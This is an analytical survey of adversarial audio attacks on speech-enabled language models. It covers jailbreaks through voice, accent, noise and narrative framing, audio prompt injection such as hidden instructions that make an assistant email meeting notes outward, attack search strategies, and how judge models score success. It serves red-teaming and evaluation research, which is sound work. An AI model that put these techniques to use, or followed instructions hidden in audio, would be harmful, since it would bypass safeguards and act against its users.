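# Search strategies for adversarial audio attacks on speech-enabled language models

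## Speech-enabled language models and the attacks made on them through sound

A speech-enabled language model is a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, that takes spoken input. Voice assistants, meeting tools and telephone agents run on such models, and some can also search the web, send email or operate other software for their user. Developers train the models to refuse requests for harmful help. In an adversarial audio attack, someone alters or adds a sound to make the model do something its developer or user did not intend, such as answer a request it should refuse or carry out an instruction its user never gave. Attackers seldom know beforehand which sound will work, so they try candidates. A search strategy determines what they try, how they judge whether it worked and when they stop.

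### How sound reaches the model

A microphone produces a waveform, a long list of amplitude values. A language model splits text into word fragments called tokens, then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) before processing it further. A speech-enabled system has to connect the waveform to the language model, and *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (Yang, Shimizu et al., 2025) sorts the ways of doing this into three designs.

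The simplest design is a cascade. A speech recogniser transcribes what the speaker said, an ordinary text model answers the transcript, and a synthesiser may read the answer aloud. The transcript keeps the words, apart from recognition errors, but loses pitch, pace, accent, anger, the speaker's apparent age and the noise in the room. Recognition errors also affect the later stages, because the language model has only the transcript and cannot go back to the recording. The cascade does give the operator a written record of every request, which a text filter can check.

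The continuous design uses no transcript. An audio encoder, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of speech, turns each short slice of sound into a vector. Encoders commonly produce 50 to 100 vectors per second, far more than the number of tokens in a transcript of the same speech, so an adapter shortens the sequence and maps it into the space of the model's word vectors. The language model then processes speech and text together. Tone, emotion and background noise can reach the model to the extent that the encoder preserves them. Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, both from 2024, use this design, and *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) found it to be the most common among models that process sound directly.

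The discrete design adds a rounding step. *Beyond Encoder Fusion* (2026) describes the usual method, which computes features for each slice of audio, sorts the features into clusters, replaces each slice with its cluster number, and deletes immediate repeats. Each cluster gets an entry in the language model's vocabulary, so speech becomes a string of tokens. Rounding erases differences within a cluster and hinders attacks that compute gradients. How much of the voice the tokens preserve depends on the features. Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic tokens, which come from networks that learn the structure of speech, from acoustic tokens, which come from audio compressors and are better for reproducing the sound of a voice. GLM-4-Voice (2024) uses discrete tokens, and *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) also lists hybrids that feed a model both tokens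 and continuous vectors.

*Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) compares discrete tokens and continuous features as inputs to the same language models. Continuous features did better on most tasks, including emotion recognition, and were less affected by noise in the recordings, but discrete tokens did better at recognising phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. These results are roughly what one would expect if rounding speech to discrete tokens preserves the words but loses some detail about how they were spoken.

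Researchers call a model of the continuous, discrete or hybrid type an audio-language model, since it takes in the sound itself. Whether it makes much use of the extra information is another matter. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines the "acoustic surplus" of a task as

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where $A$ is the audio, $T$ its transcript, $Y$ the right answer, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a factual question the surplus is near zero. For sarcasm it should be large. Billa paired a recogniser with the same language model that each open-weight speech model has inside it, and compared the two systems item by item. On sorting news stories by topic, the speech model Ultravox agreed with its matching cascade almost completely (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). On recognising emotions in television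 dialogue, the three open-weight speech models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%, below the 51.8% of a strong cascade that had only transcripts to go on.

Sound does affect the answers of such models. On sarcasm, Qwen2-Audio agreed with its matching cascade barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.05). Its accuracy was 52.8%, only slightly better than guessing. The audio changed the model's answers without improving them, which is enough for an attacker.

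### Refusal, and why it may not carry over to speech

A language model that has only learned to continue text will continue harmful text as readily as any other. Developers then give it safety training, in which they show it examples of declining harmful requests and reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden topics, and this tendency can fail on inputs unlike those in the training. According to *Acoustic Interference* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), this training still consists mostly of text and concentrates on the meaning of the words.

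Builders of audio-language models usually start from a safety-trained text model and attach an audio encoder and an adapter. Whether the model refuses a spoken request then depends on where these components map it among the internal states shaped by the text training. The model should refuse a harmful spoken request if it is mapped close to the written version, but a request mapped far away falls outside what the safety training covered.

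*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) offers some support for this picture. The experiment fine-tuned two models on harmless questions, presented as either audio or transcripts. With a quarter of the data, audio training raised the success rate of harmful requests to the model AF3 from 7.69% to 20.19%, while text training lowered it to 2.12%. Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) showed the opposite pattern. The proposed explanation is that AF3's adapter maps speech to a narrow region far from the boundary at which text training taught the model to refuse, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni keeps speech close to text. The two models also differ in many other respects, so comparing them cannot settle the question.

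For a direct comparison, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, put 246 harmful requests to twelve models, once in writing and once in a synthetic voice. On average the models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of the written requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones. The average conceals enormous differences:

| Model (2024) | Design | Written | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous | 9.6% | 58.9% |
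| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete | 18.7% | 19.5% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 26.4% for GLM-4-Voice's spoken requests, but the overall average of 21.5% can be reproduced only with the lower number.) Peng and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens, with training that interleaves audio and text, carry safety over best. Their own figures make that conclusion look too strong, because Qwen2-Audio is continuous, like LLaMA-Omni, and has almost no gap. This suggests that how the join is trained matters more than its type. Two other discrete models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, gave more harmful answers in text than in speech, and Peng and colleagues attribute this to poor comprehension of audio. A low rate on speech is therefore not always a sign of safety, since the model may have failed to understand the request.

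On newer models, the gap between text and speech has mostly closed for blunt harmful requests. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal carried over from text to speech with little loss. Gemini-3-Pro (2025) refused more often in speech, rejecting 92.1% of clean spoken requests and 82.5% of English written ones. Other safeguards carried over less well. The same model leaked credentials such as account numbers and API keys in 23.9% of written cases and 77.7% of clean spoken ones. Models also performed poorly when the voice itself was the reason for caution, as when a child asks how to use a power drill. Text training can hardly teach a model this kind of caution. The safest of three text models, told in writing that the speaker was a child, responded with suitable caution in 92.5% of cases. The best audio-language model did so in 49.3%, and GPT-4o-Audio (2024) in none.

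Speech is not always the weaker channel. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that Phi-4 gave slightly more toxic answers to audio than to text, while Qwen2 gave slightly more toxic answers to text. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), all models except Qwen2.5-Omni-7B showed better safety understanding when a query came as text. It seems safest to measure the gap for each model.

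Attacks written for text also tend to be less effective when spoken. In the AUDIOJAILBREAK experiments, Chen and colleagues used a synthesiser to read existing text attacks aloud. The attacks still worked on cascades, because the recogniser turns them back into text. On models that process sound directly, they succeeded 9.1% of the time on average, compared with 42.7% on text models. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, got above 90% on most of their models, in both text and speech, with an attack that rewords each request persuasively. However, they used forty versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if any one of them worked.

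### Three different aims

People use "audio attack" for at least three things that have little in common beyond the sound.

The oldest type of attack makes a recogniser mishear. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition: for a recording $x$ and a recogniser $f$, find a perturbation $\sigma$, no larger than a limit $\epsilon$, such that $f(x+\sigma) \neq f(x)$. For example, a customer leaves a voicemail cancelling an order, and faint background noise makes the shop's transcription software write "confirm" instead of "cancel". The attack doesn't involve safety training, and anyone with the recording and the transcript can see that it worked.

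In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. For example, someone asks a voice assistant how to break into a neighbour's car, gets a refusal, and repeats the request in one synthetic voice after another until the assistant explains. The attacker controls the whole input and doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone nearby, so it doesn't matter how strange the audio sounds.

In audio prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who alters audio that the user gives to the model. For example, a manager might ask an assistant to summarise a recorded meeting in which one participant has doctored their own audio. Colleagues notice only a little echo, but the model follows a hidden instruction to email the notes to an outside address. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* why this is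 harder than a jailbreak. The attacker can alter the recording but does not know what the user will ask, and the user may notice anything strange. The outcome also need not break any safety policy, since sending an email is an ordinary task for an assistant. The paper's method, AudioHijack, still achieved average success rates of 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour on thirteen models, when tested with user instructions that were not used to create the audio.

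The literature does not use these terms consistently. Chen and Wang's team classify jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injection. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) defines prompt injection as embedding malicious instructions to get a model past its safety constraints, which covers much jailbreaking. AUDIOJAILBREAK includes a third party with a jailbreaker's goal, a bystander who plays a sound just after the user stops talking in order to draw out a harmful answer. For each result, it helps to check who controlled the input and what counted as success.

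### Access and reuse

White-box access means that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change anywhere in the waveform would raise or lower the chance of the desired output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read answers. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an attacker can develop a sound on one model and use it against another, which is called transfer when it succeeds. For AudioHijack, Chen and colleagues assumed white-box access, reasoning that many companies publish their models or closely related ones. They then used sounds made on their own machines to trigger unauthorised actions in commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure.

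Attacks also differ in how often the attacker must search for a sound. An instance-specific attack requires a new search for every request. Most of the twelve earlier methods that Wang and Huang's team catalogue are instance-specific. A universal attack uses one sound for many requests. The attacker searches for a sound that works over a batch of example requests, then checks it on new ones. This takes more work at the start and very little later. A universal attack reduces the work for a jailbreaker, and it is the only option for a bystander who cannot predict what the user will say.

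### The search problem

Take a harmful request $q$, a set $S$ of sounds the attacker is able and willing to use, and a target model $M$ that returns an answer $M(q,s)$ when the request comes with, or in, the sound $s$. An evaluator $E$ outputs 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The attacker wants

$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s \in S} \Pr\left[E\big(q, M(q,s)\big) = 1\right]$$

using at most $B$ submissions to $M$. The formula has a probability in it because the same input can produce different answers on different occasions. For a universal attack, the average of this probability over many requests takes its place. For an injection, $E$ checks for the behaviour the attacker chose, and $S$ shrinks to sounds close enough to the original recording to escape notice.

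In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) use an evaluator that judges responses against a stated safety policy, and they average its verdicts over a set of requests to get the attack success rate. In most studies, the evaluator is another language model, called a judge model.

An attacker cannot try every possible sound, because one second of speech at a common sampling rate is 16,000 numbers. A black-box attacker also never observes the probability itself, only one answer per submission. A practical search therefore requires four choices: the candidates (which sounds from $S$ to consider), the score that measures how well a candidate did, the budget, and the selection rule that picks the next candidate. Three published attacks make these choices quite differently.

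| Attack | Candidates | Score | Budget | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, as run by Peng and colleagues | Edited versions of the spoken request | Judge's rating from 1 to 5; 4 or more is a success | 600 versions per request | Independent random edits |
| Acoustic interference, by Wang and colleagues | Synthetic clips with harmless words, played alongside a written request | Judge's rating from 1 to 10; only 10 is a success | A limited number of queries, the first ones without sound | Down a list ranked in advance |
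| AudioHijack, by Chen and colleagues | Subtly altered versions of a harmless recording | Closeness of the output to a chosen instruction | Computation on a model whose weights the attacker has | Follow the gradient |

A jailbreaker can also stop at the first success instead of searching for the best possible sound, since one harmful answer is enough. Success therefore depends heavily on how long the search can run. When Peng and colleagues timed the attacks in their benchmark, a success rate above 60% typically took at least 100 seconds per request, while around 40% could be reached in about ten.

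## What an attacker can vary in a sound

Before searching the set $S$, an attacker has to decide which properties of a sound to change. Feng and colleagues sort the published attacks on audio-language models into four layers, according to where each attack intervenes between the request and the answer. The layers are wording, manner of speaking, waveform and internal representation. (Feng and colleagues call them semantic, acoustic, signal and embedding.)

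The layers follow the order in which a request becomes something a model can process. The attacker picks words $w$ and a manner of speaking $m$, and a speaker or synthesiser $g$ turns them into a waveform. The attacker may then apply an edit $h$ to the waveform before the model's encoder $\phi$ converts it into an internal representation $z$:

$$z = \phi\big(h(g(w,m))\big)$$

Changing one term changes everything computed from it. Adding an echo to a finished recording does not change $w$ or $m$, but changing the wording always changes the waveform and the representation too. This makes it hard to tell whether a successful attack worked because of its words or its sound.

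### The four layers and their size

| Layer | What changes | What stays fixed | Number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The words of the request | The harmful aim | No useful limit |
| Manner of speaking | Accent, emotion, pace, the speaker's apparent age and gender, sometimes the language | The aim and, within one language, the words | 3,780 combinations in one test |
| Waveform | The recording, through ordinary edits or computed perturbations | Usually the words a listener would write down | 55,738,368 combinations of ordinary edits in the same test, vastly more for perturbations |
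| Internal representation | Speech tokens or encoder outputs | Depends on the method | Exponential in the length of the audio |

Attacks that vary the wording are the closest to text jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Literal attacks read an existing kind of text jailbreak aloud, narrative framing turns the request into role-play or fiction, and content dilution surrounds the request with harmless material. Feng and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests once in each way. The originals averaged 14 words, and the rewritten versions averaged between 49 and 64.

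To vary the manner of speaking, they gave a synthesiser a menu of ten languages, three degrees of accent, seven emotions, three ages, two genders and three speeds. These make the 3,780 combinations in the table, 378 of them in English. A different menu would give a different number, because a real voice varies continuously in most of these respects. Other attacks have searched a smaller part of the layer. StyleBreak (2026), for example, manipulates attributes such as age and gender.

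At the waveform layer, Feng and colleagues separate ordinary audio processing from perturbations computed against a particular model. They tested only ordinary processing, combining nine types of edit, including changes of tempo, echo, compression and added noise, with six to nine settings each. There are far more possible perturbations. If each of the 16,000 numbers in a second of speech can take 65,536 values, the number of possible waveforms has about 77,000 digits. Almost none of these waveforms sound like speech, and an attacker needs gradients or some other guide to find a perturbation.

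The fourth layer is more a place to search than a property of the sound. The attacker first looks for a useful representation and then, unless they are running the model themselves, for a waveform that produces it, since the attack has to arrive as sound. Feng and colleagues give two examples. In one, the attacker searches for a harmful sequence of SpeechGPT's discrete speech tokens and then synthesises audio from it. In the other, the attacker has access only to the encoder and learns a single change to its output that steers the model towards a chosen answer. If a model had 1,000 speech tokens, there would be $1000^{50}$, or $10^{150}$, possible sequences of 50 tokens.

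### Where the layers run together

Translation is hard to classify in this scheme. Feng and colleagues treat the choice of language as part of the manner of speaking, because translation preserves the aim of the request. But it also changes the words, and a model with mostly English safety training might answer the translated request even if it were typed. This affects much of their experiment, because 1,717 of the 2,000 recordings in their search over manners of speaking were in a language other than English.

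Spelling a word aloud changes both the wording and the delivery. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Is the Achilles’ Heel*, tested this on Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) with 50 harmful requests. They removed the most telling word from each written request, supplied it separately, and asked the model to combine the two. When the missing word came as written letters, the model gave a harmful answer to 27.33% of the requests within five attempts. The rate was 62.67% when a voice read the whole word and 70.67% when a voice spelled it.

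Most of this effect seems to come from speech. Moving from text to voice added 43 points with the spelling held constant, while spelling added 8 points, or about four requests, with the voice held constant. The experiment had no condition in which the whole word appeared in writing under the same instructions, so it is impossible to say whether spelling has any effect without sound.

Faint background noise changes only the waveform, but loud noise may also make some words inaudible, so that the model answers a different request. Feng and colleagues guarded against this by checking the audio with Whisper, a speech recogniser, and generating it again whenever Whisper got more than a quarter of the words wrong. In a sample of 160 edited recordings, the average error was only 1.9%. The limit would still allow three wrong words in a request of average length, and one of them could be the word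 that makes the request harmful. A good transcript from Whisper also doesn't guarantee that the target model recognised the same words.

In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's answer is "safe by accident", meaning harmless only because the model misunderstood the request. This was true of 9.9% of the answers from GPT-realtime-2, the safest of the eight models they tested.

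Overlapping voices raise a similar problem. SACRED-Bench (2025) combines overlapping speech, dialogue and other sounds in one input, and Feng and colleagues report that its multi-speaker dialogues worked on both open and closed models. They classify it as narrative framing, a wording attack. That seems right when the speakers take turns, since a written script could carry the same content, but less so when two people talk at once, because a transcript has to put their words in some order. One could test the effect of overlap by presenting the same dialogue as a written script, then in a single voice, then in several voices taking turns, and finally with the voices overlapping. A jump in the attack's success rate at the last step would suggest that the overlap itself contributes.

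Even a change of wording alters the length of the sound. The original requests in Feng and colleagues' test averaged about 6 seconds, and the rewritten ones 23 to 26 seconds.

### Ten models compared

Feng and colleagues tested attacks on the first three layers against ten open models, using the same 100 harmful requests throughout. They did not test attacks on the internal representation. The table shows the average and the results for three models that behaved very differently.

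| Model | No attack | Narrative framing, 1 try | Manner of speaking, 20 tries | Waveform edits, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 7.1% | 37.6% | 45.8% | 22.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 (2025) | 22% | 5% | 55% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Omni (2025) | 0% | 45% | 24% | 1% |
| Voxtral Small (2025) | 19% | 86% | 66% | 40% |

The other two wording attacks did worse than narrative framing, at 17.6% for literal attacks and 16.5% for content dilution. On average, attacks that changed the manner of speaking worked best, but the comparison is unfair because the attacks on sound had twenty tries per request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while each rewording had only one. Narrative framing might well have beaten changes of voice if it had also had twenty tries, each with a different story.

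The waveform result is better evidence that sound alone matters. The Whisper check kept the words nearly constant. The models also used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so playing the same recording twenty times should have produced much the same answer each time. The rise from 7.1% to 22.3% must therefore come mainly from the edits, though some of it may come from the judge model wrongly marking harmless answers as harmful, since twenty tries give more chances for that error. The edits nearly tripled the rate on Audio Flamingo 3 but barely changed it on Qwen3-Omni.

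The 45.8% for manner of speaking does not support the same conclusion, because most of those recordings were translations. Feng and colleagues looked at which languages, accents and emotions appeared among the successes, but they warn that these proportions do not measure what any single property contributed. It would help to search only the 378 English combinations in one further run and to play all the translations in the same neutral voice in another.

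### Sound with the words held fixed

The simplest way to isolate the effect of sound is to leave the request in writing and add audio that contains no words. Yang and colleagues did this with 350 harmful questions and four open models from 2023 and 2024, adding between 2 and 14 seconds of silence or random noise to each written question. On Qwen-Audio (2023), the added audio raised the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer in five attempts by up to 32.58 percentage points, from 19.71% with text alone. Random noise had a marked effect on all four models, while silence had a marked effect on the two Qwen models and only a slight one on the two versions of SALMONN.

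Savoldi and colleagues tested the idea again on newer models with RedVox, a benchmark built on real voices. They paired written requests with six seconds of silence, ambient noise or babble. For Voxtral, the share of harmful or borderline answers rose by up to 20 points over text alone. The share also rose for most of the other open models, though for Qwen3-Omni it rose with only one of the three kinds of audio. The proprietary models did not show this pattern. The effect of silence is a little surprising, and it suggests that attackers are partly exploiting the presence of an audio input, whatever it contains. A study of a particular sound should therefore compare it with silence of the same length as well as with no audio.

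Tests that move the request itself from text to speech need another control, which Yang and colleagues supplied. They gave each model the plain written question, then the written question with an instruction to answer in detail, and then the spoken question with nearly the same written instruction. The table shows the percentage of all attempts that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Plain text | Text with instruction | Speech with instruction |
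|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio (2023) | 7.47% | 19.49% | 56.65% |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 6.59% | 10.93% | 28.11% |
| SALMONN-7B (2024) | 24.00% | 50.46% | 52.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 0.00% | 0.11% | 0.44% |

The written instruction accounts for nearly all of the rise on SALMONN-7B, where the rate more than doubled. Without the middle column, that rise would seem to come from speech. On the two Qwen models, speech explains more of the rise than the instruction does. This matters for the paper's best-known figure, an average success rate of 69.14% for spoken questions on open models. That average includes both versions of SALMONN, whose underlying language model had no safety training for speech to undo.

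The spoken half of RedVox is harder to interpret. Savoldi and colleagues found speech to be the riskiest form of input, with harmful or borderline answers in 10% to 44% of cases depending on the model. But the spoken version splits each request into a harmful statement read aloud by a person and a short written question that follows, while the written version puts everything into a single request. The split itself may make models less likely to refuse. Giving them the same two parts in writing would test this.

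### Narrative delivery and the 98.26% result

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking result attributed to tone of voice. The study used a synthesiser to speak jailbreak prompts in each of five delivery styles from research on human persuasion, such as authoritative or warm. The method reached a success rate of 98.26% against Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

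That figure came after thirty rounds in which a language model reworded each prompt to make it more effective. The same procedure with an ordinary synthetic voice reached 89.61%, so delivery can explain at most about 9 of the 98 points, and perhaps fewer. The styled version kept the best-scoring delivery in every round, which may have led to different final wording. Replaying the final wording of each prompt in the neutral voice would control for this.

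Yu and colleagues also ran tests with fixed wording. Two of them are comparable because both use JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. One test used the plain requests, and the other wrapped them in nested stories using DeepInception, an existing text attack.

| Model (2024) | Plain request, neutral voice | Plain request, urgent voice | Story, neutral voice | Story, best of five styles |
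|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 1.0% | 1.6% | 47.33% | 66.67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.3% | 5.6% | 88.00% | 88.33% |

For Gemini, the story raised the rate by more than 80 percentage points and the style by about one. Yu and colleagues describe the change from 4.3% to 5.6% as an increase of up to 30%, which is correct in relative terms but amounts to about four requests out of 300. For GPT-4o Realtime, style had almost no effect on a blunt request but added 19 points once the story had weakened refusal, and all five styles beat the neutral voice. On a third set of requests, however, four of the five styles did no better than the neutral voice on that model.

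Their direct comparison of text, neutral voice and authoritative voice is less reliable. The column labelled authoritative contains the best result of the five styles. The comparison also lists the neutral voice's rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash as 88.0%, while the fuller results list 84.03% for what appears to be the same test. The authoritative style's rate was 87.69%, which is either 0.3 points below the neutral voice or 3.7 points above it, depending on which baseline is right.

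A smaller test with human speakers found an effect in the same direction as the tests with synthetic voices. On both GPT-4o and Gemini, an authoritative reading of the 20 prompts succeeded on two more than a plain reading. This is weak support because there were so few prompts, but it makes the synthesiser less likely to be the only cause of the effect. On the third model, Qwen2.5-Omni (2025), the story attack worked less well in speech than in text. Of the failures in speech, 86.9% were answers that broke off early or repeated themselves, and 13.1% were refusals.

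### Languages and accents

RedVox also has the broadest recent comparison of languages. Fifty-two researchers from seven European institutions recorded requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and half of them agreed to have their recordings released. Savoldi and colleagues then tested eight models, including the newest speech-capable Gemini and GPT models as of mid-2026. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of English requests and 10.0% of those in other languages. Open models caused most of the gap. Voxtral's rate of unsafe answers rose from 14% in English to 28% in French and Spanish, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was slightly lower in Spanish than in English.

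These averages combine spoken requests with written ones accompanied by silence or noise, so they show a difference between languages, not between ways of speaking. Savoldi and colleagues suspect that developers have too little safety material in other languages, which would affect text as much as speech. Their review of 38 speech models partly supports this, since only 8% came with any safety evaluation beyond English. Comparing each language's written and spoken rates for the same requests would show whether speech widens the gap. The English set drew on about twice as many source requests as the others, so the comparison should use only the requests that all five languages share.

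The evidence on accents conflicts. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) found that spoken jailbreaks beat text-only ones across languages and accents, and that synthetic non-native accents succeeded more often than native ones. Savoldi and colleagues compared real native and non-native speakers of English and found a negligible or statistically insignificant difference in five of eight models. The largest difference was in GPT-realtime-2, mainly because the model misunderstood non-native speakers more often and gave harmless, unrelated answers.

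The two results may both be right. Only five of the eighteen English speakers in RedVox were native, and the speakers asked ordinary harmful questions rather than trying jailbreaks. An attacker can also keep whichever accent works on a given request, and an average over speakers is a poor measure of how well that works. The models may also be responding to other changes that come with a synthetic accent, such as odd timing or synthesiser artefacts. A fair test would have the same bilingual speakers read identical requests in both accents, include synthetic copies of their voices, and check that the target model understood the words each time.

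## How a successful attack is scored

Attackers use a score during the search to choose the next candidate and decide when to stop, and researchers use it afterwards to measure how well the attack worked. The same judge model often provides the score for both purposes. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which tests text jailbreaks that unfold over a long conversation, uses its judge both to give the attacker feedback during the attack and to determine whether the attack succeeded. Errors by the judge can therefore misdirect the search as well as distort the result.

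Guiding a search and measuring a success rate require different kinds of score. A graded score helps the search because an answer rated 6 out of 10 is more promising than one rated 1, even if both count as failures. A success rate requires a yes-or-no judgment for each request. Most studies make that judgment by setting a threshold on a graded scale, but the threshold varies between studies.

### What a success rate counts

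Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual definition for $n$ requests with at most $K$ attempts at each:

$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, with 1 for success. The expression after the sum equals 1 if any attempt at that request succeeds, so the rate is a share of requests, not of answers. An attacker who makes 20 attempts at each of 100 requests and gets one harmful answer to each has a success rate of 100%, although 95% of the answers are harmless.

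The success rate also depends on which requests are tested. *I am bad* (2025) tested its sounds on 140 harmful requests that the model had declined without them, so that requests it would have answered anyway did not count as successes. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests with no attack, and with a sound added it answers those 20 and 40 of the other 80. The success rate is 60% on the full set and 50% on the requests it first refused. Either figure is legitimate, but rates from different studies are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

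### Refusal phrases and judge models

The simplest way to score an answer is to look for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize" and count any answer without them as a success. Nguyen and colleagues show that this method can be badly wrong. They ran eight text jailbreaks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B (2023), Vicuna-7B (2023) and Qwen3-8B (2025), using 50 harmful requests. They scored the answers with a list of refusal phrases, with a classifier trained on human preferences, and with Qwen3-30B using the published StrongREJECT rubric.

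The rubric asks whether the answer is a refusal ($r$ is 1 if so and 0 if not), and how specific ($s$) and convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The combined score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

and Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success, so the two ratings had to add up to at least 7.

| Text attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
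| Translation into less widely spoken languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested stories (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks by the first two methods and the worst by the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers that their selection procedure had picked for Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those answers contained no refusal, so they counted as successes under the phrase list. The stories are harder to classify. Judges may disagree because they apply different definitions of success, and without human labels for each answer, nobody can tell whether 0% or 37.3% is closer to the true success rate.

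The translation result gives audio researchers reason for caution, since most of the recordings in Feng and colleagues' search over manners of speaking were translations. Their judge model should avoid the crudest of these errors, but a judge that does well on ordinary English answers may do worse on replies to translated speech.

Phrase lists also miss successes, because a model can apologise and then comply. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six automatic scoring methods with the majority vote of three experts. The phrase list wrongly flagged 23% of harmless answers, while a small trained classifier missed 74% of the jailbreaks. One method tested in *JailMeter* (2026) caught 98.63% of the real jailbreaks, but only 29.09% of the answers it flagged were real ones, because it tended to count any willing-sounding reply as a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues noticed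 such replies from two audio-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and SALMONN, which often agreed to help and then added nothing.

Even careful human judges need a definition of success, and papers define it differently. *JailMeter* counts an answer as a success only if it shows an understanding of the harmful aim and responds completely. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for willingness to comply, so they counted malicious code even if it would not run. The first definition comes closer to measuring danger, while the second comes closer to measuring whether safety training worked.

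### How the threshold changes the result

Peng and colleagues count a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 as a success. A response scores 5 if it does exactly what the user wanted, and 4 if it contains clearly prohibited content without directly fulfilling the request. In the acoustic interference study, Wang and colleagues count only a score of 10 out of 10 as a success.

In a hypothetical example, two attacks each get one answer to each of the same ten requests, and a judge rates every answer out of 10. Halving each rating and rounding up converts it to a five-point scale, so 7 and 8 become 4, and 9 and 10 become 5.

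| | Ratings out of 10 | Only 10 counts | 4 or 5 out of 5 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1, 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10 | 20% | 50% |
| Attack B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 10, 10, 10 | 30% | 30% |

Suppose attack A often gets partial help, while attack B usually gets full help or none. A strict rule that counts only full help can make B look better, while a loose rule that also counts partial help can make A look better for the same answers. Real rubrics describe their levels in words, so a judge would not convert one scale to the other this neatly. Publishing every rating would let readers apply their own threshold.

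Wang and colleagues compare their results with those of Peng and colleagues, who they acknowledge used a looser rule for counting an attack as successful. They argue that an older attack with a lower success rate under the looser rule must be weaker than theirs, while one with a higher rate isn't necessarily stronger. The first claim would hold if both studies had used the same requests and judging prompt, but they did not. The requests that Wang and colleagues paired with sound in their main test were also already text jailbreaks.

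### Judge error over repeated attempts

Judge models make mistakes even on single answers. If the true success rate is $a$, the reported rate is

$$P(J=1) = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. *ATTCK-R* estimates that its judge flags about 12% of failures and misses about 15% of successes, and puts the resulting error in the success rate at about 2.5 percentage points. With those numbers, however, the error stays that small only if the true rate is between roughly 35% and 54%, where the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. An attack that never worked would get a reported rate of 12%.

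Repeated attempts make the problem much worse, because a single false alarm is enough to turn a request into a success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags only 2% of harmless answers, and an attack never works. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 attempts is

$$1 - (1-0.02)^{20} = 1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

The useless attack appears to succeed on a third of the requests. With 100 attempts it would appear to succeed on 87%.

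The 33% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent across attempts, which is a strong assumption. A model may give nearly the same refusal 20 times, and a judge that classifies the first one correctly will probably classify the others correctly too. In the extreme case, where the judge errs on every answer to 2% of the requests and on none of the others, the false success rate stays at 2% however many attempts the attacker makes. The rate in real searches is probably between 2% and 33%. Attacks that vary the sound widely get more varied answers, which moves the rate closer to 33%.

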